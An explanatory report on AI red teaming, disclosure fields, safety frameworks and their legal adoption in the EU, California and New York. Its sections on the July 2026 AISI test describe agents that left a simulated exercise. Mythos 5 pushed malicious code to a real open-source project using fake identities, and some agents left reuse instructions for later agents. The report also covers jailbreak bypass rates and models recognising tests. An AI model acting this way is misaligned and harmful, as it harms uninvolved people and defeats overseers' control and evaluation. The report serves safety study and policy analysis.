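# Red-teaming registries and voluntary safety frameworks as precursors to mandatory compliance in the EU and other large markets

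## Red teaming, safety frameworks and the laws that now refer to them

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. The companies that build the most capable AI models began doing it before any law required it. They publish some of their findings in system cards, which are documents released with a new model that describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Many of these companies have also written safety frameworks, policies that set out which risks a developer tests for, at what level of risk it acts, and what it then does. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that build on these practices. Depending on the law, a developer must test its models adversarially, publish a framework, or follow the framework it has published. Some of these duties lead to reports to authorities, which could be gathered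 in a registry, a maintained collection of entries in a common format with stated rules for who files what and when.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game of the early nineteenth century in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red pieces for its enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would and report the weaknesses for repair. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units to challenge the assumptions behind a plan as well as its defences.

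AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security and use it more loosely. A security red team tries to break into a particular machine or network, and it is usually clear whether it got in, but the target is vaguer with a language model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and afterwards described a typical exercise, in which testers are told what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, to draw out the forbidden behaviour. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, lists strategies including swamping the model with complex content, feigning a harmless need for harmful material and injecting malicious code. If an attack works, the developer can add a safeguard against it. What counts as a failure depends on the instructions, and when a company organises the exercise,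 its own predictions about harm shape the scenarios and the choice of testers.

Red teaming has no generally accepted definition. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called it a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues still use nearly the same words as their working definition. EU lawmakers used the term "adversarial testing" instead, and the documentation rule quoted in CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* gives red teaming as an example of it. Most participants in the CSET workshop agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners disagree. Red teaming is hardest to distinguish from capability elicitation, which means testing a system to learn what it can do. People in the field often use the two terms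 interchangeably, even though a biologist who questions a model with its safeguards switched off is measuring its knowledge and has no defences to defeat.

The scope of red teaming is also disputed. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams look for flaws in a model and neglect the people, software and institutions around it, although red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about whole plans. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of red teaming in computer security and would do better if it also examined the parts of a system that are not AI. Scope matters legally because the EU duty described below refers to adversarial testing "of the model", and a chatbot connected to a search engine can fail through that connection even if the model behaves well in isolation.

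### Benchmarks, audits and certificates

Model evaluation is the general term for structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including benchmarks and red teaming. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. A benchmark would put a fixed set of questions to the model and score the answers by a fixed rule, so that different models can be compared. Red teaming is more open-ended. Two virologists might spend two weeks with the model, following up whatever looks promising, and find three ways past its safeguards.

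An audit is mainly a check on conduct. An independent examiner compares the developer's records with criteria set beforehand, such as the developer's own safety framework, and reports whether the virologists had their fortnight and what the company did about the three methods. Certification goes further and gives a yes-or-no result. A recognised body attests that a product or organisation meets a published standard, so that customers and regulators can rely on the certificate without repeating the work. In practice these activities overlap, since an auditor may commission a red team and a certifier may ask for benchmark scores.

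Red teaming alone is a poor basis for certifying an AI system. According to CSET, an exercise can prove that a system has a weakness but cannot guarantee that it has none, and the field has no accepted way to show that one system received better red teaming than another. A proposal before New York's legislators would add a requirement for independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

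### Degrees of obligation

Most of the arrangements relevant here fall between voluntary and mandatory, and a six-step scale is enough to place them.

1. A bare promise. Canada's voluntary code for generative AI suggests adversarial testing, and the government recommended it to developers "in advance of binding regulation", as IAPP reports. A company that signs and then does not test breaks no law, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. The binding regulation then before Parliament lapsed in January 2025.

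2. A promise with a reputational cost. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. With a public document and a date, anyone could check who had delivered.

3. A promise whose breach is punishable. Under SB 53, California's law on developers of the largest models, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a fine of up to one million dollars per violation, as Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain.

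4. A duty to publish. SB 53 belongs here too, because a large developer in California may not simply decline to have a framework. It must put one on its website and cover a list of topics, including how it assesses catastrophic risk and how it protects its models from theft. Much of what the framework promises on those topics remains the developer's choice.

5. A duty to test. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to perform model evaluation, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in the words of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Lawmakers wanted this done above all before a model first reaches the market, by internal or independent external testers, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*.

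6. Permission needed before release. Neither the EU nor California nor New York demands this for general-purpose models. The AI Act comes near it in another field: some providers of biometric identification systems will need a certificate from an independent body before they can sell. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027, on the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

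A rule's place on this scale can depend on enforcement as much as on wording. The EU's testing duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine only a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). California's SB 53 took effect in between, on 1 January 2026. For seven months, a large developer risked a fine in California for breaking its own written promise, while no authority could yet fine it for skipping tests that EU law required.

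The EU code of practice is hard to classify as voluntary or mandatory. Providers can sign and follow it to show compliance with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta has not signed, but the Act's duties are mandatory. Kodama and Chen point out that a company outside the code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

EU and California law both identify the most advanced models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's is ten times higher, at 10^26, a figure also used in the American executive order of 2023.

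There are two usual ways to estimate the number, which the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a publication of the Commission's research centre, calls parameter-based and hardware-based. A common rule of thumb for the parameter-based method is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training run. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU line. The hardware-based method starts from the machines. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second together. They reach 10^25 in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. The main training run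 is not the whole of the legal sum, either: EU lawmakers also count the computation spent on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning before release.

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but the EU threshold counts the operations used to train it. The reasons are in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and acknowledges that the full range of a model's abilities may become clearer only once it is on the market. Compute is known earlier because training a large model takes planning and a company must allocate the computing power in advance, so the law can ask for early notice. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* states that a provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, within two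 weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

The compute thresholds in the EU and California have different legal effects. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and triggers the duty to test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's threshold applies to the developer. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, but its stricter requirements, including the duty to publish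 a framework, apply only to developers with revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls within the EU presumption but does not bring its developer under SB 53. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model above California's threshold would be covered by SB 53 but would not have to publish a framework.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. EU lawmakers foresaw this and told the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other possible measures, such as benchmark results, revenue and number of users, and California's revenue test shows that legislators can combine measures. The Californian legislature also recognised, in the findings included in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB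 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Timeline

- 21 July 2023: seven American AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, including red teaming before release.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments and promise to publish safety frameworks.
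- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, as the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) notes.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- 29 September 2025: SB 53 becomes law in California, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office begins to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
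- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act takes effect, and large developers must register with the state by that day, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The order of events in the list does not prove that legislators turned companies' earlier promises into law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of SB 53 to a report by a Californian expert group and notes the law's similarity to a bill that New York's legislature had already approved, so legislators had models other than company practice to work from. A binding rule may also be no improvement if it only requires what developers were already willing to do. Do voluntary disclosure and safety frameworks prepare the way for binding rules, and do those rules improve on them?

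## What a red-teaming disclosure contains and what it can show

A red-teaming disclosure is a statement to the public or an authority of how someone red-teamed an AI system and what they found. A full disclosure has eight fields: who tested the system, which version of the model they tested, what access they had and which safeguards were in place, how long they tested, what methods they used, what succeeded, what the developer fixed, and what remains open. Few disclosures include all eight, and the missing fields limit what an outsider can conclude from the rest.

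### Why each field matters

A developer's own staff know the system best, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Outside testers are freer to report problems, though they may get less time and information. A reader therefore needs to know who did the testing and who paid for it.

A disclosure has to describe the safeguards on the model version that was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the company's most capable model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the same underlying model, offered to organisations that apply for access. Sending a dangerous request to Mythos mainly tests what the model can do, while sending the same request to Fable also tests whether the safeguards block it.

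Testers can be wrong about what a model has access to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. A disclosure written at the time would have had an incorrect access field.

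The time spent and the number of attempts show the scale of the search. Finding nothing in an afternoon is weak evidence compared with finding nothing in six months, but a document can report either as "we found no serious problem". The methods field can stay general, because printing a working attack would help attackers more than readers. Readers only need to know whether people or programs carried out the attacks, and whether they used single messages or long conversations, because the result does not cover kinds of attack that nobody tried.

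The last three fields record which attacks succeeded, what the developer fixed, and whether anyone tested the fixes. If a disclosure lists successful attacks without fixes, readers can't tell whether the weaknesses remain. A reported fix is little evidence that a weakness is gone until someone has repeated the attack.

### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The table shows what its executive summary reports about safeguards against hacking for each of the eight fields.

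| Field | What the cyber paragraphs give | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Anthropic | Any outside tester of these safeguards |
| Version | Fable 5.1, with Mythos 5.1 as the less restricted form | Whether testers attacked the final release |
| Access and safeguards | Classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) block much the same exchanges as in Fable 5, but now allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code | What testers knew about the classifiers |
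| Duration | Nothing | Hours, testers and attempts |
| Methods | Nothing on how testers attacked the safeguards | Human or automated, short or long |
| Successes | No evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" | Less severe jailbreaks, and where "critical" begins |
| Fixes | Fewer harmless requests blocked than Fable 5 blocked at launch | Weaknesses found and repaired before release |
| Still open | Classifiers still block some harmless work, and Anthropic is still improving their robustness | Known ways past them |

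A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. The sentence about critical jailbreaks is the main finding in these paragraphs, but the summary does not indicate, even roughly, how many attempts it is based on.

Other parts of the summary disclose more. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how far the model could automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, a change it would have had little reason to publish if it only wanted to advertise.

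The card soon went out of date because Anthropic released version 5.2, with its own card, ten weeks later. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the new card in order, with separate parts on biological threats, cybersecurity, general safeguards and agent safety. METR's report on the model's capabilities is in a subsection of another part. Anyone who wants the eight fields for version 5.2 has to collect them from several parts.

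OpenAI describes its methods a little more fully in the GPT-6 Astra system card. It reports jailbreak testing by its own staff and by outsiders, new rounds of automated red teaming, and regression tests, which repeat attacks that worked in earlier testing periods. Regression tests are directly relevant to the "fixes" field because they show whether an old weakness has come back.

### Channels other than the system card

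The developer writes the system card and chooses what goes into it. External evaluators such as METR sometimes publish their own reports, and a developer may also include their results in its card. Government institutes can get deeper access than most outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, can have a developer switch off its cyber classifiers to test the model without them.

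Bug bounties bring in more people by offering outsiders money for each weakness they report. Participants choose their own methods, but the company sets the terms, including whether they may publish what they find. Companies also set the terms in many other systems for reporting flaws.

Public red-teaming events are the most open channel. The best known took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, where about 2,200 people attacked eight language models from different companies. Such events produce a wide variety of attempts from people a developer would never have hired. But each participant has little time, and the organisers decide beforehand which failures earn points.

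Researchers at Data & Society, an American research institute, studied three public red-teaming events and interviewed 26 people for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They ask whether the public at such events is protected or merely used as a resource, and who defines a failure. If the organisers award points for extracting a credit card number but none for eliciting bad medical advice, a clean result on medical advice doesn't show that the model's advice is safe.

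### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI tasked AI agents with breaking into simulated computer networks and retrieving protected data. AISI and the developer both published accounts of what happened, so outsiders can compare them.

AISI's *Incident Report* contains most of the fields. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and they stopped every run within an hour. AISI found that in 10 runs agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source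 project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Much of the report is about AISI's own mistakes. Nobody was watching the runs live, and in some of them the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing live monitoring. It says the faulty instructions don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because in some runs an agent went outside the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

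On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had behaved this way. Both replayed the recorded run without a real internet connection, changed the model's input, and checked whether it continued.

For the AISI report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the model submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was genuine. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Yet after about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person.

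According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from early points in the run. The share fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, however, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model continued because of a kind of "momentum".

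The two sets of results are compatible if timing matters. A warning before the attack had taken shape made a large difference, but later information made almost none, and AISI made its edits late. A reader who saw only Anthropic's 13 per cent, or only AISI's finding that edits made no difference, would have been misled.

In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between tester and developer over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models becoming more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot settle the question, partly because they lack information about how Anthropic trained its models.

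Two accounts are better than one, but these are not fully independent. AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings as they worked, and only a few researchers on each side could analyse the unredacted transcripts. Both relied on simulated tool responses, and both drew conclusions from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Anthropic was not lenient with its own model, though. Bot Mutiny reports that the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI is also giving METR access for a third review.

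### What 3,000 failed attempts prove

CSET's point that red teaming can prove a weakness but never its absence has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that testers make n independent attempts to break a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the probability of seeing no success at all is

(1 − p)^n

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

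p ≈ 3/n

If testers make n attempts and none succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 attempts, the bound is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. But a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean about 1,000 successes in a million attempts, and a popular model receives far more than a million requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million attempts without a success.

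Small samples with some successes are just as uncertain. AISI saw 3 attacks in 25 samples after telling Mythos 5 not to attack, a rate of 12 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 31 per cent.

This bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that later attackers draw from the same pool of attempts as the testers. Suppose the 3,000 attempts were really 30 strategies with 100 small variations each, and that each strategy either works or fails in all its variations. The testers then have only 30 independent observations, so the bound rises to about 10 per cent, and it applies only to strategies like the 30 they tried.

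Adaptive attackers violate the assumption because they learn from each failure, which gives their thousandth attempt a better chance than their first. Once an attack works, they can repeat it and share it, so the success rate may jump from nearly zero to nearly one overnight. Failed attempts from a fixed list, however many, put no upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate.

The agents in the July test were adaptive in this sense. In the run that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 first tried methods within the rules and turned to the open-source project after they failed. The runs were also not independent. AISI reports that one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and that later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21 per cent, but it would be a mistake to calculate a margin of error in the usual way,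 which treats the runs as 43 separate trials.

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a similar case. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that its own staff and outsiders had red-teamed the model's cyber safeguards, and described the classifiers as effective at detecting cyber use. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by 1 July a jailbreak had prompted American export controls, and Anthropic had added a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That is a good result against one known technique. But if 1 per cent of attempts still get through, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

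### When the model recognises the test

Counting attempts also relies on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. AISI's researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July behaviour was a one-off, and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, also ran the simulations. In the table, "practical barriers" means the model stopped mostly because it could not see a way to carry out the attack.

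| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
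| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros in the table have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds or harmful, which is what a tester hopes to see. But newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

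The zeros also don't show that the true rate is zero. A rate of 0.3 per cent requires at least about 300 runs. If Opus 5.5 also had 300 runs, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on its true rate. The bound would be higher if repeated runs of the same exercise tend to end the same way.

GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89 per cent of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. The researchers point out that its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model is aware of the simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real people.

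Cheating of this kind also distorts tests of skill. An agent that obtains the protected data by leaving the exercise has not shown that it can solve the exercise, but a score based only on whether it obtained the data would be the same either way.

Developers' own tests can miss behaviour that outside testers find. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, since AISI tested only hacking tasks and had the cyber classifiers switched off, but nobody could have predicted AISI's finding from Anthropic's.

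Failures that have already happened can go unnoticed. Anthropic first looked for unauthorised break-ins by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts and identified three incidents. It acknowledges that this scan missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. A disclosure that reports "no incidents" should therefore state how many records were checked, and how.

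### Borderline cases

A benchmark score on its own is not a red-teaming disclosure. It becomes part of one when the developer explains where the attacks came from and reports what fresh attacks on the new model found. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for comparing the models on a fixed set of attacks, but OpenAI could have produced them without searching for new weaknesses in Astra. A score is closer to a disclosure when the test set comes from red teaming, as with the requests from human red-teamers that OpenAI reused to compare the two models. Those requests record what worked or nearly worked earlier.

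A bounty with no published findings also falls outside the definition. Readers learn from the announcement that a company invited attacks and what it would pay, which covers part of the method and none of the results. If the company added a sentence reporting that 400 people had taken part for a month and none had earned the top prize, that would be a minimal disclosure. Readers could then ask how much effort the participants had made.

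AISI's August report is an incident report, though it contains most of the fields of a red-teaming disclosure. The July exercise was meant to measure hacking skill, and no one was trying to make the agents misbehave. The October report discloses the 100 simulated exercises, which are red teaming in the full sense because the researchers built them to see whether models would attack outsiders.

A result shown only to a regulator counts as a disclosure, because the definition includes statements to an authority. Signatories of the EU code of practice give reports of this kind to the AI Office. A regulator may see details that would be dangerous to publish, and it can ask for the transcripts behind a claim. But other researchers cannot check the result, and customers may never learn that it exists.

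## What a voluntary safety framework commits a developer to

In a safety framework, a developer writes down before testing what it will do if red-teaming finds, for example, that its model can help with a biological weapon. The finding alone does not stop the developer from releasing the model.

### The parts of a framework

A complete framework has six parts: the risks the developer tests for, the capability thresholds at which it acts, the tests that show whether a model has reached them, the safeguards the model then needs, the people who decide, and the procedure for changing the framework. The procedure for changes deserves as much attention as the thresholds and safeguards, which get most of the discussion, because a threshold that a company can rewrite in a week constrains it little.

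Frameworks usually link thresholds to safeguards through if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky set out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays release, or even development, until it is. This form is attractive because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does, and nobody pays for the safeguard before then.

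Thresholds are difficult to define precisely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one of the most exact attempts, a threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. AI can also cross it by doubling the rate of progress, provided that the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. In Anthropic's example, developers triple their computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The definition left unclear whether steady progress would count if it would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that it would not, and the company concedes that the threshold "has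 proven difficult to operationalize".

### From a test result to a release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December. A model reaches the policy's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

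The policy sets no test score that determines whether a model has reached this threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, so its staff weigh the test results and make a judgement. In September 2026 they found that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help non-specialists make a known weapon, a finding that closely matches the threshold.

Based on that judgement, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, security controls, and continual red teaming and bug bounties to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from the classifiers, which allows a less restricted product such as Mythos.

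Anthropic also set a red-teaming goal of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic made this assessment itself, by comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September.

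The next step is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Not every release comes with a report, but if a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the Risk Report and make the final decision on the release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, receive the report afterwards. Their explicit approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other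 companies' models already pose.

Anthropic's firmest promises in this policy concern procedure. It would break the policy if it switched off its classifiers or stopped publishing Risk Reports. It would not necessarily break it if someone got past the classifiers, because it expects to keep meeting its own safety criteria but "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who adapt. The yearly outside review likewise checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

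OpenAI's Astra model is an example of a threshold taking effect before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that less than two weeks later the company was strengthening its monitoring, which took about 20 per cent more computing. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each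 step.

OpenAI had therefore begun to act on a suspicion more than three weeks before it was sure. An if-then commitment ought to work this way, since a company that waits for certainty may already have built the dangerous model. But the framework was not the only reason for the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had also raised concern that summer.

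### The biological threshold at three companies

The table compares the biological and chemical thresholds of the three companies that wrote the earliest frameworks. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the wording of version 3.0, from September 2025, while the company's other entries reflect version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
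| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon and use it | High: meaningful help for people with basic relevant training to create a known threat | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Upper threshold | The model replaces scarce world-class specialists in developing a novel weapon | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can complete the work without people | No separate upper level |
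| Response | Classifiers, access controls, security and red teaming | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, before release at High and during development at Critical | A safety case before broad release, and stronger security |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group and oversight by a board committee | An internal governance body |

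The lower thresholds look similar but could classify the same model differently. Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but can't help with spreading it. Read literally, OpenAI's High level would cover this model, because that level concerns creating a threat. The model might fall short of Anthropic's threshold, which also requires help with using the weapon. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the expected harm, which depends on how many people would try and how often they would fail at the later steps.

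Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's upper threshold compares it with what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed year, each new model could be compared with the one before it, and a developer could go from harmless to dangerous models through small improvements that never cross the threshold.

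Some frameworks specify the required safeguards more precisely than others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic names particular protections, which an outsider can look for. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 raises security against misuse to a level it calls 2+. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, this means level 2 of RAND's security scale plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The commentary also finds the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement.

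For the upper threshold, Anthropic promises less than it recommends. It wants every developer at that level to show that even a well-funded group is unlikely to jailbreak the model or steal it, which would probably require RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses, and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. It justifies the difference by pointing to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

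### Who has published one

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, the original sixteen and four that joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published frameworks, including Naver of South Korea. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six other signatories that had published none. Three of the six were Chinese: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents that METR listed separately. The number of published frameworks may well have risen since, because California's duty to publish began in January 2026.

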